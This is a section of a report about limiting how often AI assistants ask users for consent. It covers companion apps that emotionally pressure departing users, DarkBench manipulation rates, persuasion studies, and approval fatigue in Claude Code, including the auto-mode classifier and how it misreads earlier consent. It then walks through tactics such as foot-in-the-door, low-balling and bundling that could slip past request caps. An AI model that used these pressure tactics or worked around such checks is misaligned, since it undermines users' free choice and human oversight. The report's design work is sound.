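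### Appeals when the user says goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and most of them earn more the longer people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave. They had a language model play the user in six popular apps, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times in each app and classified the replies.

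None of the replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, pressed the user to stay. In the other five apps, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies contained an emotional appeal to stay, ranging from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon. The appeals appeared after short conversations, so they were evidently not limited to users with a long attachment.

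To find out whether the appeals work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built on GPT-4. They then told each person to say goodbye, and the companion gave one of six replies, chosen at random. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these replies in a short exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

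| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in a stage direction | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Remarks that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
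| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every appeal kept people longer than the neutral reply. Participants' ratings suggest that curiosity and anger, not guilt or enjoyment, explain the extra messages. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back after an appeal. In three quarters of these, the person repeated that they were leaving. In 43%, the person replied politely, as they might to another person, sometimes taking care not to hurt the chatbot's feelings.

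The participants had not decided to leave on their own, though, and someone with a train to catch might ignore the same message. The appeals also held people's attention for only another minute or so, which doesn't show that they would get people to hand over an address or buy a subscription.

In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,160 people chat for either 5 or 15 minutes before the farewell, and tested only the promise of one more thing. It worked equally well after both, so appeals to curiosity apparently don't need a relationship to build first. But ten extra minutes is a small difference compared with months of daily use, and the researchers think appeals to guilt or obligation could grow stronger with a closer relationship.

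### How readily language models apply pressure

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests general chatbots for manipulative behaviour. The researchers wrote 660 prompts meant to provoke such behaviour, gave them to 14 models and had three language models judge the 9,240 replies. On average, 48% of replies showed the behaviour their prompt was meant to provoke. The category closest to what the companion apps do is "user retention", in which a chatbot tries to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is. The judges found it in 77% of the relevant replies, from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

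These rates are high partly because the prompts invited the behaviour, so they do not show how often ordinary users encounter it. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since replaced them. DarkBench also tests one reply at a time, so it cannot detect a sequence of requests. Kran and colleagues say nagging could appear in assistants that send push notifications, but they did not test for it.

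More recent research has measured whether models can change people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Further training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive than the experts.

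An assistant based on a current model can therefore probably argue for a request better than the people who asked for favours in most of the classic experiments. We don't know how much more often people would agree as a result. Granting access to a mailbox has consequences that shifting an opinion in a conversation does not, so people may be more reluctant to do it.

### What a 97% approval rate means

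Coding agents offer little argument when they ask for permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, still asked by default before writing a file or running a command in March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

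An approval rate of 97% could mean that nearly all the requests are good, or that people have stopped reading them, which engineers call approval fatigue. For example, two users might each see 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and approve 97%. A careful user refuses all ten, plus 20 harmless ones that look odd. A careless user refuses 30 at random, through slips and irritation, and has about a 74% chance of approving all ten dangerous ones.

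Telling the two users apart requires some requests that clearly should be refused. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study, and at some point in each session replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts, which is slightly above the 3% rate at which Claude Code's users refuse ordinary commands.

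Fatigue would explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but people who get through 50 prompts in a session may also click faster to begin with. The testers had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, so quick approval was less foolish than it would be at work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was promoting auto mode as a replacement for most of the prompts. Even so, the true refusal rate could be much higher than one in seven and the prompts would still not look like good protection.

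Developers report similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The habit was only slightly less common among people who carefully checked most of the agent's code (61%) than among the others (67%).

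Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for some actions, compared with 43% of those who were not aware of one. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how many prompts they approve. The sample was not representative, and the answers are self-reports, in which people probably understate, if anything, how carelessly they approve actions.

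Part of the explanation is that supervising an agent competes with the work it is meant to help with. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe. Some prompts are also hard to judge however long the user takes. The study of file damage cited earlier, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to decide.

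Many users had stopped the prompts before the default changed. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run almost anything. Frequent asking can thus lead users to grant one very broad permission, after which the agent rarely asks again.

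When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. They may read plans more closely than single commands because a plan concerns what they want done, or plans may be wrong more often. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said agents should check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted a pause when the instructions were ambiguous. A cap that cut all requests equally would remove these requests along with the routine ones.

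### What changes when software does the asking

An AI system differs from researchers who ask people in person in several ways that could make sequences of requests more effective. Some of these differences already appear in products, but there is little evidence on how they affect whether people agree.

Unlike a charity collector, who forgets who gave a dollar last month, an AI assistant can store what a person granted, what they refused and how the request was worded. Companion apps can already remember earlier chats, so De Freitas and colleagues ran their tests in new accounts or fresh conversations to keep that memory from affecting the replies. None of these studies tested whether reminding people of an earlier yes makes them more likely to agree again, as Dolinski's account of foot-in-the-door predicts. An assistant could also use its memory to protect users, by not repeating requests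 they have refused.

An earlier approval can mislead a classifier, as it might well mislead a tired person. The classifier in auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for instance because the user had approved a similar action earlier.

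Software can also tailor each request to the person. This ability has been observed, but in political experiments Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising the message mattered less than training and prompting. Another way to tailor is to choose the size of the next request, which requires only the person's last answer. A chatbot can do this more easily than a form that shows all its questions at once. Adam and Benlian note in *From web forms to chatbots* that websites are increasingly replacing forms with chatbots to get people to disclose more. Systems that choose each step to suit the individual are an obvious next development, but so far they are only expected.

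Human askers get tired and embarrassed, and like the students at Stanford they tend to give up too early. Software does not tire or get embarrassed, and coding agents already ask some users to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. The results with planted commands suggest that these users wear out. But those prompts are mostly about new actions, so we can still only extrapolate about whether people give in to an assistant that repeats the same refused request for months.

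A company can spread its requests over several agents or products. For example, a calendar assistant could make the small request and a shopping assistant the large one. This should work, since the foot-in-the-door effect usually holds when someone else makes the second request. Experiments with groups of machines have tested whether a machine is more persuasive when others are present, with mixed results. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), some participants discussed their eating habits with a persuading agent while a second agent either gave way or held out, and participants were more easily persuaded when the second agent gave way. But in *Impact of robot size and number on human-robot persuasion* (2024), a study with 73 participants, people were more receptive to a single robot than to a group. Neither experiment divided a sequence of requests between agents.

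The most important difference may be that developers can tune an AI on what succeeds. Researchers have observed this for opinions, in the 51% gain from training. The same methods also made the models' claims less accurate, so a system that learns to persuade may also learn to mislead. For sequences of requests, tuning is only expected, but it could happen without anyone planning to manipulate people. A company that rewards a model for approvals, or keeps whichever version of a dialogue gets more of them, would gradually select the sequences that work.

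User complaints might not correct this. Messages promising one more thing kept people in the conversation longest, yet people who read them were no more inclined to abandon the app than those who read the neutral reply. A company that tracked both engagement and cancellations would see only a benefit from these messages, so it would probably keep them and drop the needy and coercive ones, which put people off.

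### The limits developers set

The rules from Anthropic and OpenAI described earlier deal mainly with what a request contains and whom it serves. Anthropic's ban on exploiting emotions appears to cover an AI companion that claims to exist only for the user. It is less clear whether either company's rules cover an honest request that a person finds hard to refuse because of what they agreed to the day before.

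Anthropic sets a numerical limit on repeated attempts in auto mode. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to the user. Anthropic describes this as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. The rule counts refusals instead of requests, so it limits persistence. However, it covers only the classifier's refusals and does not restrict how often an agent may ask again after a person has said no.

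Anthropic also removes the agent's own explanations from what the classifier reads, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. But a human user sees those explanations in the conversation, including any reassurance that an action is safe. Designers could at least keep the prompt itself neutral. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, each prompt described the action without recommending approval.

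None of these studies capped the number of requests an AI could make and measured whether people then agreed to less, or to things they wanted more. Such a trial may exist elsewhere, but the evidence usually cited for asking less comes from other kinds of studies. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found that sending every risky action to a person can be less safe than sending fewer, because each request uses up attention, but this result comes from a model of a reviewer who tires, not from real reviewers. Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands that testers mostly approved. Auto mode interrupts people far less often, but it also hands most of the decisions to a different reviewer, so its success does not show that the testers would have caught more if they had seen fewer prompts.

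## Deciding what counts as one request

Anthropic can count blocked actions exactly because its own software does the blocking, but requests to people are harder to count. A company that caps its assistant at three requests a day has to decide what a request is, when two requests are the same, how long a refusal lasts and whose requests go into the total. Legislators, phone makers, charity regulators and the House of Commons have all made some of these choices, and each of their rules lets some requests go uncounted.

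### What adds one to the count

Regulation F, the American rule on debt collectors that took effect in November 2021, sets a numerical limit on calls. The law presumes harassment if a collector telephones someone about a particular debt "more than seven times within seven consecutive days", or calls again within seven days of a conversation about it. Unanswered calls count towards the seven, but texts and emails do not. Because the limit is only a presumption, a collector who makes five calls in one morning may still be harassing the person.

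Counting calls also misses what happens during a call. A charity fundraiser who asks for £20 a month, then £10, then £5 has made three requests and used door-in-the-face twice in one conversation. The UK's Code of Fundraising Practice bars fundraising that is unreasonably persistent or puts undue pressure on people, but it sets no maximum number of requests per call. This wording covers tactics nobody thought to list, though fundraisers may disagree about when persistence becomes unreasonable.

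Phone makers have set exact limits on how often an app may ask for certain permissions. Since 2021, an iPhone app that wants to track someone across other companies' apps and websites has had to ask through a prompt that Apple controls. Apple's documentation calls this a "one-time request", and the prompt reappears only if the user deletes and reinstalls the app. Android counts refusals instead. Since Android 11, released in 2020, a second tap on "Deny" stops an app from showing the system's prompt for that permission again. Closing the prompt with the back button does not count as a denial.

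The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) has a similar gap. It requires gatekeepers, very large platforms such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, to get users' consent before combining personal data from separate services. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper may not repeat a refused request "for the same purpose more than once within a period of one year". In 2025 draft guidelines from the European Commission and the EDPB (the board of the EU's privacy regulators), the year starts only when a user actively says yes or no. If the user closes the prompt, the gatekeeper may show it again until they answer, as long as it follows consumer law, for example by not forcing an immediate choice where the user should be able to put it off.

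About half of participants in the cookie-banner experiment thought that closing a banner meant refusing it. Under the draft guidelines, users who think the same about a prompt could close it and see it again the next day. Google's Chrome browser is stricter about dismissals. After a user has dismissed a site's request for a permission three times, Chrome blocks the site from requesting that permission again for a week.

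### Screens that come before the official prompt

A limit on a phone's official permission prompts does not limit requests an app makes on its own screens. Suppose an app can show the official prompt for notifications only once. It can first show its own screen, with the buttons "Yes" and "Not now", and bring up the official prompt only if the user taps "Yes". If the user taps "Not now", the phone does not count this as a request, and the app can show its own screen again every day.

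These screens also inflate the official acceptance rate. If 300 of 1,000 users tap "Yes" on the app's screen and 270 of them then accept the official prompt, the official rate is 90%, although only 27% of users have agreed. The app can still ask the other 700 again. Saying yes to the first screen may also make users more likely to accept the official prompt.

Apple and Google give developers nearly opposite advice about screens that explain a permission request. For permissions such as location, camera and tracking, Apple's design guidelines allow such a screen only if it has a single button that leads to the official prompt. Users can't put off the decision, but their refusal always counts. Google tells Android developers to include a "no thanks" button so that people can carry on without granting the permission. This is more polite, but tapping that button doesn't count toward the two denials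 that stop the prompts.

An AI assistant can do the same thing in conversation. It can mention that it could help more if it could see the user's email, and show the official permission box only once the user sounds willing. A cap on permission boxes would not count these conversations.

Reminders raise the same problem. Hung describes how LinkedIn users agreed to send one email inviting their contacts to connect, and LinkedIn then sent each contact up to two reminders, so a contact could receive three requests when the sender had approved one. The company settled a lawsuit over the reminders for $13 million in 2015.

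### When two requests are the same

The Digital Markets Act treats requests as the same if they have the same purpose. In their draft guidelines, the European Commission and EDPB add that a gatekeeper should not reword or otherwise slightly modify a request and present it again for the same processing and essentially the same purposes. Without this guidance, rewording would be the easiest way around the rule, especially for a language model, which can phrase a question in many ways.

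It is harder to decide how broad a purpose is. The draft treats personalising content, personalising advertisements and developing services as three purposes, each of which needs its own opt-in. Users can then accept one and refuse the others, but the company has three requests to make and later repeat. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, objected that the guidelines would vastly increase the number of consent requests. A company can avoid much of this by putting three switches on one screen, which interrupts the user once and still records three answers.

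The debt-collection rule has the same weakness. Its limit applies to each debt, so a collector can call someone with three debts 21 times a week without exceeding it, even though the person hears the same collector asking for money each time.

Under a House of Commons convention that goes back to 1604, members may not bring back a question that is "the same, in substance" as one the House has already decided in the same session. On 18 March 2019 the Speaker, John Bercow, invoked it against the government's plan for a third vote on its agreement to leave the European Union. The House had rejected the deal by 230 votes in January and by 149 on 12 March. Bercow said the second vote had been in order because the government had obtained legal changes from the EU after the first vote, but it could not put the same proposition again.

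On 29 March the government asked the House to approve the withdrawal agreement without the accompanying declaration on future relations. Bercow accepted this as a different question, and the House rejected the agreement by 58 votes. Over three votes, the number of members in favour had risen from 202 to 242 to 286. Repetition may have helped, but the prime minister had also promised to resign if the deal passed, and the date of the UK's departure from the EU had moved. The rule forced the government to change its request but did not stop it from asking again.

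In October 2019 Bercow refused to let another government repeat a vote two days after the first, because both the motion and the circumstances were in substance the same. Considering circumstances too helps with cases like the museum and zoo trips in the 1975 experiment, where the same reason for refusing applies to both requests.

An assistant often doesn't know why the user refused, and asking "why not?" can be a way of pressing for a yes. It therefore needs a test for whether a new request repeats the refused one that works without knowing the reason. The safest test is to compare what each request would give the assistant if the user agreed. A request to access the user's inbox and a request to "sync messages for better suggestions" are the same if both would let the assistant read the same email.

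The Commons also has a judge who does not belong to the government making the request, and a software company has no equivalent. A growth team that decides whether its own new prompt repeats an old one will probably find many differences. Someone outside that team should decide doubtful cases, and the assistant should treat a doubtful request as a repeat until that person has decided.

### How long a refusal lasts

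Most of the privacy rules set a waiting period. After a consumer tells a business not to sell or share their personal information, California law requires the business to "wait for at least 12 months" before asking again, as Hung notes. In 2020 the French privacy regulator, CNIL, advised websites to remember refusals of cookies as well as acceptances, and described keeping those choices for six months as good practice. A website that remembered only acceptances would keep asking people who had refused.

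The Digital Markets Act is unclear about when a gatekeeper may repeat a request that a user has refused. Its ban on repeating a request "more than once" a year appears to allow one repeat, and nothing in those words prevents a gatekeeper from making it the day after the refusal. The draft guidelines seem to be based on the assumption that no repeat is allowed within the year. The European Commission (2026) expected to adopt the final version in the last quarter of 2026.

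In November 2025, the Commission proposed a shorter wait for cookies as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. A website would have to wait at least six months after a refusal before asking again for the same purpose. PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, reported that the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, kept this wait in an earlier compromise text. The Council shortened it to four months in the position it agreed on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Neither version is law. The European Parliament has yet to adopt a position, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects it to do so in February 2027, citing Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Parliament and the Council must then negotiate.

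These differences matter less than they may seem to, as long as the same asker makes every request. As in the earlier example of daily prompts, the table assumes that each time, 2% of the people still refusing agree. It includes a repeat that falls on the last day of the year.

| Wait after each refusal | Repeats in a year | Refusers who have agreed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (California) | 1 | 2% |
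| 6 months (CNIL's advice, Commission's proposal) | 2 | 4% |
| 4 months (Council's position) | 3 | 6% |
| 7 days (US debt collectors, after a conversation) | 52 | 65% |
| 1 day (a daily prompt) | 365 | 99.9% |

Shortening the wait from six months to four adds two percentage points, while lengthening it from a day to a few months removes nearly all of the effect. This suggests that a rule-maker should worry more about whether companies can avoid the wait than about its exact length. The table does not show that six months is better than three, because the 2% is invented and no published trial seems to have compared waiting periods.

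There are several ways around a limit on repeat requests. Reinstalling an app brings back Apple's prompt, and a new parliamentary session lets the government raise an old question again. When a user is not signed in, the draft guidelines on the Digital Markets Act let a gatekeeper ask again if the user deletes the cookie that recorded the refusal or visits on another device. Someone who regularly deletes cookies to protect their privacy would therefore see more requests than someone who never does.

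A company can also reverse a user's choice without asking. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop its apps from switching users back to a personalised feed after they had chosen one without profiling. In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* similarly advised platforms to honour users' choice of feed and not to nudge them towards profiling. The DSA (Digital Services Act) is the EU's law on online platforms, and the GDPR is its general privacy law.

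Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, bars platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It allows the Commission to issue guidelines on certain practices, including asking people to "make a choice where that choice has already been made". It sets no limit on the number of requests and no waiting period between them. The ban excludes practices that EU privacy or consumer law already covers, which probably leaves out many of the prompts that matter most, such as requests for personal data and offers of paid plans.

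A waiting period can also get in the user's way. Someone who refused to share their location in January may want directions in March. California's regulations allow for similar cases. If a consumer starts a transaction that requires the sale or sharing of their data, the business can tell them so before the waiting period ends. An assistant needs a similar exception, or it will have to fail at a task without saying why.

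### Whose requests go into the count

These waiting periods all apply to each asker separately. Suppose someone refuses cookies on 50 websites they visit regularly. Under the Council's four-month wait, those sites could make 150 more requests over the next year. If the person had a 2% chance of accepting each one, independently of the others, they would have a 95% chance of accepting at least once.

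In 2016 the Fundraising Standards Board, which then oversaw charity fundraising in Britain, reported on the post sent to Olive Cooke, a 92-year-old poppy seller from Bristol. It found that 99 charities held her details and that she had received an estimated 466 mailings in one year. That is fewer than five from each charity on average, so a limit of one mailing a month per charity might have changed very little. The Fundraising Preference Service, which opened in 2017, lets people stop mail and calls from the charities they name. Earlier plans had included a single request that would stop mail and calls from all charities.

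The US "do not call" registry comes closer to a shared limit. A person registers a telephone number once, and sellers must check the list at least every 31 days. But as Hung explains, the registry does not cover political calls, charities, debt collectors or surveys. A company that has recently done business with someone may also call until that person asks it to stop. An AI assistant that someone already uses would nearly always fit that exception.

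Software could automatically apply one refusal to many requesters. An iPhone has a switch that stops all apps from asking to track its owner. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have made websites honour a signal sent by the user's browser, but the Council deleted that article. Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied*, reported that a coalition wanted the article restored, with binding signals that users could set separately for each company and purpose. A person could then refuse advertising cookies everywhere while allowing one news site to remember their settings.

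Shared counting requires a record of refusals, which is itself personal data. For people who are not signed in, the European Commission and EDPB recommend a marker that is the same for everyone who has refused, so it can't identify anyone. An assistant usually knows who its user is, so its developer can keep one record for all of its products. A record shared between companies would do less harm if it were kept on the user's device, where an assistant could check whether the user has refused something without learning who else had asked.

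### A "do not nag" setting

Hung doubts that a regulator can say how many repeats are too many. One or two notifications do little harm, and people disagree about when they become a nuisance. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, can act against unfair practices only if they cause substantial injury, and annoyance usually doesn't qualify. Hung therefore proposes to let each person decide, through a "do not nag" setting in a browser, device or app.

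People who turned the setting on would see "no" as well as "yes" and "not now" whenever a company asked for something. After a "no", the company could not repeat the request, at least until it had a new or improved feature to offer. Congress would make the rule law, with fines for each violation and protection for companies that made honest mistakes, and the FTC would enforce it.

The failure of "do not track", a browser setting that asked websites not to track people online, shows why penalties are needed. Nearly all websites ignored it because they faced no penalty for doing so. The telephone registry was enforced with fines, and more than 70% of Americans eventually registered their numbers. Even so, a critic whom Hung cites considers the registry a failure because it stopped only the callers who obeyed the law.

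Companies might object that the setting violates their freedom of speech. American courts allow restrictions on truthful commercial speech if they directly serve a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. Hung argues that the setting would pass, because a federal appeals court upheld the telephone registry in 2004, partly because people choose to join it and it restricts only sales calls. The court also relied on the special privacy of the home, which is a less obvious reason to restrict a prompt in an app that someone has chosen to open. Hung acknowledges that telemarketers call strangers, while a nagging company often has a contract with the person it nags.

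Another objection is that the setting puts the work on consumers, who already have too many choices to make. Hung replies that millions of people joined the telephone registry. But they registered once to stop calls from every seller. If each app had its own "do not nag" switch, someone with 40 apps would have to find 40 switches, and the people whom prompts wear down most easily may be the least likely to look for them. Hung's reply is much stronger for a single switch that covers every app on the phone.

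Companies that can no longer nag might also turn to worse tactics. Hung replies that the likely replacements involve deception, which the FTC can already punish. That answers the worry about hidden charges and false countdowns, but the foot-in-the-door technique doesn't require deception. A company could respond to the setting by making an honest small request and then an honest larger one, neither of which repeats anything the user has refused.

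The exception for new or improved features is also broad. Software companies release improvements every week, so an assistant could truthfully say that its email features are better than last month. A narrower exception would allow a new request only if the improvement changed what the user would give up, for example if the assistant could now search email on the user's phone without sending it to the company.

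### A definition for an AI assistant

The following definition combines the parts of these rules that seem to work. Its numbers are judgements that a developer should adjust after testing.

1. A request is any message, spoken remark or screen that urges the user to provide, buy or allow something. Reminders, screens before an official prompt and new arguments after a refusal each count as another request, and so does a change to terms the user has accepted.
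2. Several choices on one screen count as one request if the user can refuse each of them separately. The assistant records each answer.
3. A request is a repeat if a yes would provide all or part of what the user refused, for substantially the same purpose. Wording and channel make no difference.
4. A "no" lasts for 12 months. "Not now" or a closed prompt lasts for a week, and the second one in a row counts as a "no".
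5. All of a company's assistants, agents and other products share one record for each user. Deleting an app or changing device does not erase it.
6. The user can reopen a subject at any time. If a task they set requires something they have refused, the assistant may say so once during that task and must offer to continue without it.
7. Confirming a step that is hard to undo, in a task the user set, does not use up the cap. The assistant logs the question and may not add any other request to it.

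For example, suppose a user refuses on Monday to let an assistant read their mailbox.

| What happens next | How the definition treats it |
|---|---|
| On Tuesday the assistant asks again in different words | A repeat, which it may not make |
| It asks to read only the subject lines | A repeat, because this is part of what the user refused |
| The same company's shopping agent asks for the mailbox | A repeat, because the products share a record |
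| The user asks for a flight confirmation that is in the mailbox | The assistant may explain once that it would need access |
| The assistant asks to see the calendar | A new request, which uses up one of the day's three |

The treatment of subject lines is the most debatable. It blocks the door-in-the-face tactic, but some people who refuse access to a whole mailbox would be glad to share part of it. The assistant can avoid this problem by offering both options from the start. In the 1975 zoo experiment, fewer people agreed to the smaller job when they heard about both together than when they had first refused the larger one. Offering both therefore seems to put less pressure on people than retreating from a large request, and they can still choose the smaller one.

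Rule 7 could become a loophole if an assistant described every request as a safety check. The log makes this easier to detect, because a reviewer can see how many confirmations were for steps that really were hard to undo.

The definition restricts requests that follow a refusal much more than requests that follow an acceptance. If the user shares the calendar on Tuesday, the assistant may ask for contacts on Wednesday and bank statements on Thursday, because each is a new request, within the daily cap, for something the user has never refused.

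## Running escalating requests through the limit

Before anyone relies on a limit, a developer should work out how far a series of granted requests could go. A first check needs only arithmetic. Suppose an assistant may spend up to $20 on a purchase without asking, and each of its requests is to raise the current spending limit by 10%. It asks for $22, then $24.20, and so on.

Companies are already building products that need a limit like this. *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026) describes a Wallet feature that lets ChatGPT's agents make purchases for users. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that Walmart announced in October that its customers would be able to set spending limits for AI agents and require approval before a purchase. Someone will choose the initial spending limit, and an assistant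 may later ask to raise it.

### Ten per cent at a time

If the user grants n requests, the limit becomes 20 × 1.1ⁿ dollars. Granting one request a week multiplies the limit by 1.1⁵², or about 142, in a year.

| Granted requests | Limit after a year | Time to pass $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One a month | $63 | 3½ years |
| One every two weeks | $238 | 84 weeks |
| One a week | $2,840 | 42 weeks |

In every row, the limit passes $1,000 at the 42nd yes. A cap on the number of requests determines how soon that happens but sets no maximum amount. *UK shoppers cap AI spending at GBP £150 per purchase* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports an industry poll of more than 1,000 British consumers, who would let an AI spend about £150 per purchase without approval. An assistant whose limit started at £20 would pass £150 at the 22nd yes.

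The steps are small only as percentages. The first request is for $2 more and the 52nd is for $258 more, nearly 13 times the original limit. If every request were for $2, a year of weekly approvals would raise the limit to only $124. The larger figure assumes that people compare each request with their current limit, not the original $20. The experiment on cancer donations gives this some support, since people accepted an increase of a third more readily than a doubling, but it tested only one increase per person.

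Under the same formula, with a cap of three requests a day, an assistant whose requests were always granted would have a limit above $1 million on day 38. Nobody would agree to that, so a realistic calculation has to include refusals.

### What a refusal changes

Suppose the user has a 95% chance of saying yes each week, however high the limit already is. The chance of 52 yeses in a row is 0.95⁵², or about 7%, so about 93% of users refuse at least once during the year. But if the assistant asks again the week after each refusal, the user still says yes about 49 times on average, which brings the limit to about $2,200.

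If the first refusal ends the series, half of all users finish at $69 or less. The average is higher, at $394, because the 7% who never refuse still reach $2,840 and account for half of that average.

The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of agreement. Two of these rates come from Claude Code, where users approve 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of plans. Those users were not deciding about money, so the rates are included only to cover a plausible range.

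| Chance of a yes each week | Users who never refuse in a year | Average limit if the assistant asks again next week | Average limit if the first refusal ends the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 21% | $2,470 | $835 |
| 95% | 7% | $2,240 | $394 |
| 80% | Almost none | $1,090 | $33 |
| 61% | Almost none | $435 | $24 |

If each refusal delays the assistant by only a week, the limit grows to more than 20 times its original size, even with a user attentive enough to refuse two plans in five.

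A tighter cap also slows the series, but only for a time. If users have a 95% chance of agreeing to each request and refusing has no other consequence, one request every two weeks gives an average limit of $212 after the first year and $2,240 after the second. A rule that ends the series at the first refusal permanently keeps half of users at $69 or less, however often the assistant may ask. The consequence of a refusal therefore matters more in the long run than the number of requests.

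Under the definition in the previous section, a "no" lasts for 12 months, so within the first year it has the same effect as ending the series. Afterwards the assistant may start again, and a user who says yes 95% of the time grants an average of 19 requests before each refusal. Over many years, that averages about 14 yeses a year, which nearly quadruples the limit each year. A long wait greatly slows the escalation but doesn't set an upper bound.

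### Each tactic against a cap of one, two or three

The spending example uses one kind of sequence, but a cap also has to deal with others. The table below shows whether each tactic fits within a plain cap of one, two or three requests a week. "Fits" means that the assistant can complete the whole sequence within a week. The cap only counts requests and keeps no record of refusals. A daily cap of the same size would be looser in every row.

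| Tactic | One a week overall | Two a week overall | Three a week overall | The same cap for each topic separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a refused request | One attempt a week | Two attempts a week | Three attempts a week | No change |
| Foot-in-the-door | Takes two weeks, and probably still works | Fits | Fits | Fits even a cap of one if the small request is on another topic |
| Two small requests, then the target request | Takes three weeks | Takes two weeks | Fits | Fits even a cap of one if all three topics differ |
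| Door-in-the-face | Takes two weeks, which is probably too long to work | Fits | Fits | No change, since both requests usually share a topic |
| Low-ball, if new terms don't count | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Low-ball, if new terms count as a request | Takes two weeks, with unknown effect | Fits | Fits | No change |
| One request for many things | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits, if the cap files the bundle under a single topic |
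| A hint that leads the user to offer | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Under a cap of two requests, an assistant could use foot-in-the-door by asking on Monday to remember which seat the user likes on trains, and on Thursday to raise its spending limit to $50. To use door-in-the-face, it could ask for a $500 limit and, when refused, ask for $40. Granting the second request would double the limit at once, which would otherwise take eight of the 10% steps.

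Applying the cap to each topic separately makes the foot-in-the-door technique easier to use. The seat and the spending limit are different topics, so both requests fit within a cap of one per topic, even on the same day. *Commitment and Consistency* (Isenberg and Brauer, 2014) says the preparatory act can be almost anything relevant to the target, including a survey, a petition, a bumper sticker or an article to read. A designer can therefore choose one that the cap counts as a different topic. An invitation to read an article about saving money may not even look like a request. A cap on the total number of requests would at least count both the seat and the spending limit.

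Low-balling uses only one request if the cap treats new terms as a correction. For example, the assistant asks to raise the limit to $22, and the user agrees. The assistant then explains that the $22 applies to each item rather than each order, so an order of five items could cost $110. If the change counts as a new request, a cap of one request a week makes the assistant wait a week before proposing it.

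Counting a request with changed terms against the limit creates a problem when the terms really have changed. An airline may raise a fare after the user approves a purchase but before the assistant makes it. If the assistant has already used its one request, it has to leave the ticket unbought, because the user never agreed to the new fare. Designers should decide in advance how the assistant reports this, or it may treat the earlier approval as covering the new price.

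### One request for many things

An assistant that may ask only once a week could ask to raise the limit, save the card and renew subscriptions automatically, all with a single "Accept" button, and this would count as one request.

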